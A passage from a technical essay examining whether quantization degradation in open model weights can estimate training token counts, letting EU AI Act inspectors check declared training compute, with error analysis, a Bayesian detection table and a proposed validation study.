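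These differences are mostly smaller than the errors in the Llama 3 estimates, but they would still matter in a dispute, since a developer and an inspector could report different numbers without either being wrong. Distillation and pruning are more serious, because the compute can be far from 6ND even if D is exactly right.

### Measurement errors and recipe errors

More careful measurement would remove some of the errors. Huang and colleagues round their perplexities to one decimal place, so the change from 6.1 to 6.5 for GPTQ with groups of 128 weights on WikiText2 could correspond to between 0.25 and 0.66 trillion tokens. Reporting more decimal places would eliminate this uncertainty with no extra work.

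The limited length of the test text adds a sampling error. Mintlify's *llama perplexity* page shows a sample result of 6.407 ± 0.039 for a 4-bit model, an uncertainty of 0.006 nats in the loss. If the errors for the original and quantized models were independent, their difference would be uncertain by about 0.009 nats. For a degradation of 0.06 nats, that is an uncertainty of 14 percent, which becomes about 26 percent in the calculated token count. In practice the errors largely cancel, because a difficult passage raises the loss of both models. The llama.cpp documentation distributed by Debian describes how to take advantage of this by saving the original model's output for the whole text and then comparing the quantized model with it. An inspector can also use longer texts, several kinds of text and several quantizers.

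None of this reduces the error caused by an unknown training recipe. If a high peak learning rate has halved a model's degradation, averaging over 100 texts gives a more precise estimate of the halved value, and the token count calculated from it is still too low by a factor of 3.7.

The earlier experiments indicate how large such errors could be. Switching optimizers, as Watts and colleagues did, would lower the estimated token count by a factor of 2.9. The three versions of Pythia-160M that differed only by chance, in data order or initial weights, would give token counts up to a factor of 2.2 apart, even in the less damaging 4-bit format.

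Calibrating on more models helps only up to a point. Suppose that models with the same N, D and P vary in log degradation with a standard deviation of s. If an inspector averages n independent reference models, the standard error for one new model is

s × √(1 + 1/n).

The 1/n term comes from uncertainty about the average and shrinks with more references. The 1 comes from the new model's deviation from that average, which more references cannot reduce. With ten references, the error is within 5 percent of its minimum.

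Suppose that unknown recipes typically change degradation by a factor of 2, chance differences between runs by 20 percent and measurement errors by 5 percent. The factor of 2 is only an assumption, because no one has measured how much recipes vary among current models. If the errors are independent, their logarithms combine as the square root of the sum of squares, and the typical error in D is a factor of 4.0. It would still be 4.0 with no measurement error. A 95 percent interval would extend a factor of about 15 in each direction, or from 1 to 220 trillion tokens for a model trained on 15 trillion. To determine D to within a factor of 2 with the same confidence, an inspector would need a combined error in Δ of about 20 percent, which is no more than the assumed variation between runs with the *same* recipe.

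### Predicting token counts for unfamiliar models

Instead of relying on these assumptions, an inspector could test the calculation directly by fitting a formula to some model families, predicting the token counts of another, and comparing the predictions with the known values. No published study appears to have done this with quantization degradation. In their check on Llama and Qwen, Ouyang and colleagues held no models back, and they predicted degradation from the token count, not the reverse.

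*Task-Stratified Knowledge Scaling Laws for Post-Training Quantized Large Language Models* fits a formula to 245 quantized versions of smaller Qwen3 models, then uses it to predict the scores of six versions of Qwen3-32B, which was left out of the fit. The average errors are 2.9 and 5.5 percent for two types of task. But the formula has no term for training tokens, so these errors don't show how accurately a token count could be calculated from degradation.

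The closest test of an inverse estimate concerns model size. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (2026) estimates a closed model's parameter count from how well it has memorized well-known texts. The test leaves out each of 19 dense models in turn, fits the curve to the other 18 and infers the size of the missing one. For closed models, the goal is a minimum size rather than a point estimate. The paper also includes a simpler test, predicting which of two models is larger, on all 342 ordered pairs. Both ideas would suit token counts, since a lower bound or a ranking requires less precision than a point estimate.

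A realistic test of a token-count estimate would leave all of one developer's models out of the fit. If the inspector left out only Llama 3 8B, the test would be too easy because the fit would still include Llama 3 70B, which has the same token count and a similar recipe.

Another approach is to look for traces of training directly in the weights. In *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) used the length of each token's embedding vector, which tends to grow as the token appears more often in training. Some rows of the embedding table exist only to pad it to a convenient size, so they show what a vector looks like without training. Zhang and colleagues built a calibration curve for each model from ordinary tokens, whose frequency they estimated from public text. They then used the curve to estimate how often the 256 tokens that represent single bytes had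 appeared in training.

For the bytes used to spell out rare characters, the result agreed with estimates from public text to within a factor of 4 for Qwen3.8-27B and to within about 12 percent for MiniMax-M3.1-Flash. For two other models it was too low by a factor of 50 to 60, because the vectors of very frequent tokens get shorter again. One of those models, Qwen3.5-9B, has the same vocabulary as Qwen3.8-27B, so even closely related models can need different curves.

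This method can't replace quantization as a source of D, because it estimates a token's share of the training text and not the total. Alibaba has not disclosed the total for Qwen3.8, so Zhang and colleagues had to use Qwen3's 36 trillion to convert shares into counts. The method's advantage over quantization is that each model's weights contain both the untrained rows and the tokens needed for calibration. Without such an internal reference, an inspector can interpret a degradation of 0.06 nats only by comparison with other models.

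*Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights* (2024) addresses a related problem, estimating how much data someone used to fine-tune a model. It trains a predictor on many examples of the small matrices that a method called LoRA adds to a model, and it reports promising results. Researchers can cheaply produce large numbers of such fine-tuned models, with any dataset size they choose, but they can't do the same for pretraining runs of trillions of tokens.

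## Could an inspector use the measurement to check a declared training run?

The European Union's AI Act uses training compute to decide which rules apply to a model, so a developer could avoid some of them by understating its token count. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model that can generate language, images or video normally counts as a general-purpose AI model if its training took more than 10²³ operations. Above 10²⁵, the Act presumes the model poses systemic risk, and its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

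Developers calculate the compute themselves, using the method in an annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission gives 6ND as an approximation for dense language models and asks for estimates accurate to within 30 percent. One of its examples is a model with 600 million parameters and 36 trillion training tokens, which comes to 1.3 × 10²³ operations.

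Outsiders often can't repeat this calculation because they don't have the token total. Zhang and colleagues found no published total for Qwen3.8, MiniMax-M3.1-Flash or MiniCPM5-2B. In *Limite 1B*, Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues (2026) compared the training compute of several open models, but they had to assume that Alibaba trained Qwen3.5 on the 36 trillion tokens it had reported for Qwen3.

The authorities can ask developers for technical documentation, including the computational resources used. But the Act may exempt free and open-source models from this requirement if they don't pose systemic risk. An open model whose developer declares fewer than 10²⁵ operations may therefore have public weights and no documentation. A test that needs only the weights would be most useful for such a model.

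### When the token count matters

For many models, the parameter count is enough to tell whether training compute exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP. A model with 8 billion parameters would need 208 trillion training tokens to reach that threshold, almost six times as many as Qwen3 was trained on. If developers train on anything from 1 to 40 trillion tokens, an inspector needs the token count only for dense models with between about 40 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters. Evidence about quantization is scarcest for models of this size. Ouyang and colleagues fitted their law to models with at most 12 billion parameters. Llama 3 70B is in the range, but its outlier weights make it a misleading guide.

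Even a correct count of training tokens may not give the total compute that counts under the law. If a developer generates 100 private synthetic samples and trains on the best 10, the European Commission counts the compute for generating all 100. Suppose a 200-billion-parameter model is trained on 5 trillion tokens, of which 1.2 trillion are synthetic, and another model of the same size generated ten tokens for each one kept. Training takes 6.0 × 10²⁴ operations and generation takes another 4.8 × 10²⁴, so the total is above the threshold. The model was never trained on the discarded text, so no test of its weights could detect that text.

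### What an inspector might have access to

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) is an early, detailed proposal for verifying training compute. AI chips would save copies of the weights in their memory at random times, each with a hash, a short code that identifies the copy. The developer would keep a transcript of the run, containing the training data, settings and intermediate checkpoints. The inspector and developer would then check together that the training it describes produces the saved weights, using methods that keep the data and model confidential. Inspectors would also examine a random sample of chips for tampering and track chip sales to prevent training on undeclared hardware.

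Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could catch a run of 10²⁵ operations anywhere in the world with 90 percent probability, assuming 10 million chips. His proposal depends on solving several problems that were unsolved when he wrote it, such as telling a faked transcript from a real one. If inspectors had an authentic transcript, they could count its tokens and would have little need to measure quantization degradation.

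Actual inspectors may not get a model's weights. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to request information, evaluate models and fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can evaluate models before their release, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The unit responsible for evaluations had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The 2025 guidelines left the details of these powers to later legal acts and don't specify whether evaluators would receive the weights. Without the weights, an inspector would have to let the developer quantize the model and report the loss, and a dishonest developer could substitute a different model.

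An inspector who has the weights might try to put checkpoints from one run in order, test a declared token count against reference models trained with the same recipe, or estimate the token count for a model whose recipe is unknown. Each task is harder than the one before because it leaves more of the recipe uncontrolled.

### Ordering checkpoints from one run

Checkpoints from a single run are the easiest to compare because they share their size, data and optimizer. Degradation rose at each of the eight Pythia-160M checkpoints listed earlier, so an inspector could have sorted them correctly without labels. The same method would have failed on SmolLM3, whose degradation stayed nearly flat over trillions of tokens while the learning rate was constant.

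A correct checkpoint order is also weak evidence about the total number of training tokens. A developer could take an undeclared model already trained on 10 trillion tokens, train it on 5 trillion more, and hand over only the later checkpoints. Those checkpoints would be genuine and in the right order, but the developer would have declared 5 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion.

### Testing a declaration of 5 trillion tokens

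Suppose a developer trains a dense 200-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens but declares 5 trillion. The declared compute is 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the systemic-risk threshold, but the true figure is 1.8 × 10²⁵. If degradation scales with training tokens to the power of 0.525, Ouyang and colleagues' exponent, the model should degrade about 1.8 times (3^0.525) as much as the declaration implies. Their joint formula gives a degradation of 0.19 nats at 4 bits, compared with 0.11 for the declared run.

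The inspector needs a reference to know how much quantization would degrade a model trained as declared. The best reference would be another 200-billion-parameter model trained on 5 trillion tokens with the same recipe, but training it would take as much compute as the declared run. The inspector could instead require the developer to train two models a hundredth of the size, one on 50 billion tokens, which matches the declared tokens per parameter, and one on 150 billion. Together, they would take only 0.04 percent of the declared compute.

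The inspector would then have to scale the result up to the full model, and the two laws give different scaling factors. For a hundredfold increase in size at equal D/N, Kumar and colleagues' exponents predict 2.1 times the degradation and Ouyang and colleagues' predict 4.0 times. The choice of law therefore changes the expected value by a factor of 1.9, slightly more than the difference the inspector is trying to detect.

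Differences in recipe can have just as large an effect. Watts and colleagues reduced degradation by a factor of 1.75 by changing the optimizer. Even with the recipe fixed, degradation differed by up to a factor of 1.5 among the three versions of Pythia-160M in the less damaging 4-bit format. The signal may also be much smaller than a factor of 1.8. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found comparable degradation in 160-million-parameter models whose token counts differed by more than a factor of 8. If large models trained with a constant learning rate and a short decay behave the same way, tripling the tokens would cause almost no detectable change in degradation.

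A short Bayesian calculation with illustrative numbers shows how useful such a test would be. It assumes that 50 of every 1,000 declarations understate the token count threefold and the other 950 are true. The inspector flags a model if its degradation is more than 1.33 times the expected value, a threshold halfway between 1 and 1.8 on a logarithmic scale. The calculation also assumes that the logarithm of degradation is normally distributed across otherwise comparable models, with degradation varying by 20 percent when the recipe is known and by a factor of 2 when it isn't.

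| Assumption | False declarations flagged (of 50) | True declarations flagged (of 950) | Chance that a flagged declaration is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known recipe | 47 | 54 | 47% |
| Unknown recipe | 33 | 322 | 9% |
| Known recipe, but tokens have no effect | 3 | 54 | 5% |

If the inspector does not know the training recipe, a flag raises the probability of a false declaration only from 5 to 9 percent, and the absence of a flag lowers it to 2.6 percent. The inspector would accuse about ten honest developers for every dishonest one. Knowing the recipe makes the test much more useful if the token effect is real and the reference models are good enough, but even then, more than half of the flagged developers would be honest.

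The probability that a flagged declaration is false depends on how suspicious the inspector already was. If other evidence had put the probability at 50 percent, a flag would raise it to 66 percent with an unknown recipe and 94 percent with a known one.

A flag could at most justify asking for records, which would be much stronger evidence. The European Commission also accepts estimates based on hardware, which multiply the number of chips by their running time, peak speed and average utilization. Its guidelines give an example with Nvidia H100 chips at 50 percent utilization. At that rate, training this model on 5 trillion tokens would take 3.4 million chip-hours, and 15 trillion would take 10 million. Tripling the tokens therefore triples the chip-hours, but it less than doubles the degradation. A developer that really used 5 trillion tokens would have needed 10 million chip-hours only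 if its chips had run at 17 percent utilization.

### Innocent explanations and deliberate concealment

High degradation could come from outlier weights or from a long period at a low learning rate. An inspector can find outliers in the weights, but the learning-rate schedule isn't in the weights file, so the inspector would have to ask for it and decide whether to believe the answer.

Low degradation doesn't clear a developer either, because weight averaging or low-precision training can produce it. Honest developers have good reason to use these methods because they want their models to run well at low precision. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues recommend checking robustness to quantization whenever developers choose training settings for a large run. Prignano and colleagues chose their form of weight decay partly to prevent large weights that make quantization harder. As more developers do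 this, inspectors who rely on reference models from earlier years will expect too much degradation and underestimate token counts.

A dishonest developer also has a reason to reduce degradation deliberately. Shavit assumes an adversary who breaks the rules only when it can still appear to comply. To hide a threefold understatement, such a developer would need to lower the degradation by 44 percent, about as much as Watts and colleagues did by changing the optimizer. The detection rates in the table assume that developers who make false declarations don't try to lower the degradation, so the rates are probably too high for the cases that matter most.

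### Estimating the count for an unknown model

If the developer declares nothing and the recipe is unknown, the inspector has to rely on a curve fitted to other developers' models. Under the assumptions of the previous section, a 95 percent interval for the token count runs from about one-fifteenth of the estimate to about 15 times the estimate. The inspector could place a model clearly on one side of the 10²⁵-operation threshold only if the compute estimate were below 7 × 10²³ or above 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations.

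A coarse test could still be useful. Shavit notes that missing a violation of less than a factor of 2 may matter little, because the loss falls only slowly with extra compute. Quantization is far less accurate than that. If recipes vary twofold, the declared token count would have to be too low by a factor of about 77 for an inspector to flag 95 percent of false declarations and only 5 percent of true ones. That is close to the ratio between Llama 3 8B's 1,900 tokens per parameter and the compute-optimal 20. The measurement might therefore distinguish a heavily overtrained model from a compute-optimal one, if the 2024 trend holds across developers.

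*Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tries to recover training data by searching public text for passages that would push a model from its original weights towards its fine-tuned ones. In a news classification test, a model trained on the selected passages reached 80 percent accuracy, compared with 65 percent for random passages and 88 percent for the real data. But the method needs the original weights and assumes that the number of training steps is known. The number of steps multiplied by the batch size gives the token count, which is what an inspector would be trying to find out.

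The embedding-vector study that Zhang and colleagues published in November 2026 is closer to the inspector's problem. Its clearest result concerns whether a token was trained at all. Thirteen of the 256 possible byte values cannot occur in valid UTF-8, the standard text encoding, and in all four models the vectors for exactly those thirteen stayed far shorter than those of trained tokens. The study's estimates of how much training a token received were much rougher. They depended on an assumed mixture of training data and could not separate pretraining from later stages. Because they were estimates of shares, they also could not distinguish 5 trillion training tokens from 15 trillion with the same mixture.

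### A study that would measure the error

The error rates in the table are guesses, but researchers could replace them with measurements from open models with known token counts. These should come from as many developers as possible, and could include Pythia, OLMo 2, SmolLM3, Apertus, Llama and Qwen3. Limite 1B, which Prignano and colleagues trained on 237 billion tokens, would be a useful addition because few of the other models share its optimizer. They released both the base model and an average of three copies, each trained further on a mixture of about 6 billion tokens. The two releases have nearly the same token count, so comparing them would show how much averaging and a little extra training change the degradation.

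The researchers should fix the quantizers, group sizes, test texts and software before they measure anything. GPTQ at 3 and 4 bits with groups of 128 weights would be a reasonable main test, with round-to-nearest and random noise as checks for outliers. They should convert every loss to nats per character. There is no official procedure. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the Commission had not yet requested harmonized standards for general-purpose models.

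Next they would leave out all of one developer's models, fit the curve to the rest, predict the missing token counts, and repeat this for each developer. They should measure error as a ratio, so that estimates of 5 trillion and 45 trillion tokens count as equally wrong for a model trained on 15 trillion. They also need a simple baseline that ignores quantization and guesses the token count from the model's size and release date. Degradation is useful only if it improves on this baseline, which might do quite well because developers have trained on more tokens each year.

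An inspector could catch threefold understatements, with 5 percent false alarms and 5 percent misses, if the typical error in D were no more than a factor of 1.4. For tenfold understatements, a factor of 2 would be enough. Researchers could use the same data to test false declarations directly, by pairing each held-out model once with its true token count and once with a third of it, and counting how often the test flagged the true and false declarations.

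The number of developers limits how much such a study could prove, because each model family is closer to one independent test than to several. If a study covered 15 families and raised no false alarms, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 18 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Showing that the rate was below 5 percent, at the same confidence, would take 59 families with no false alarms.
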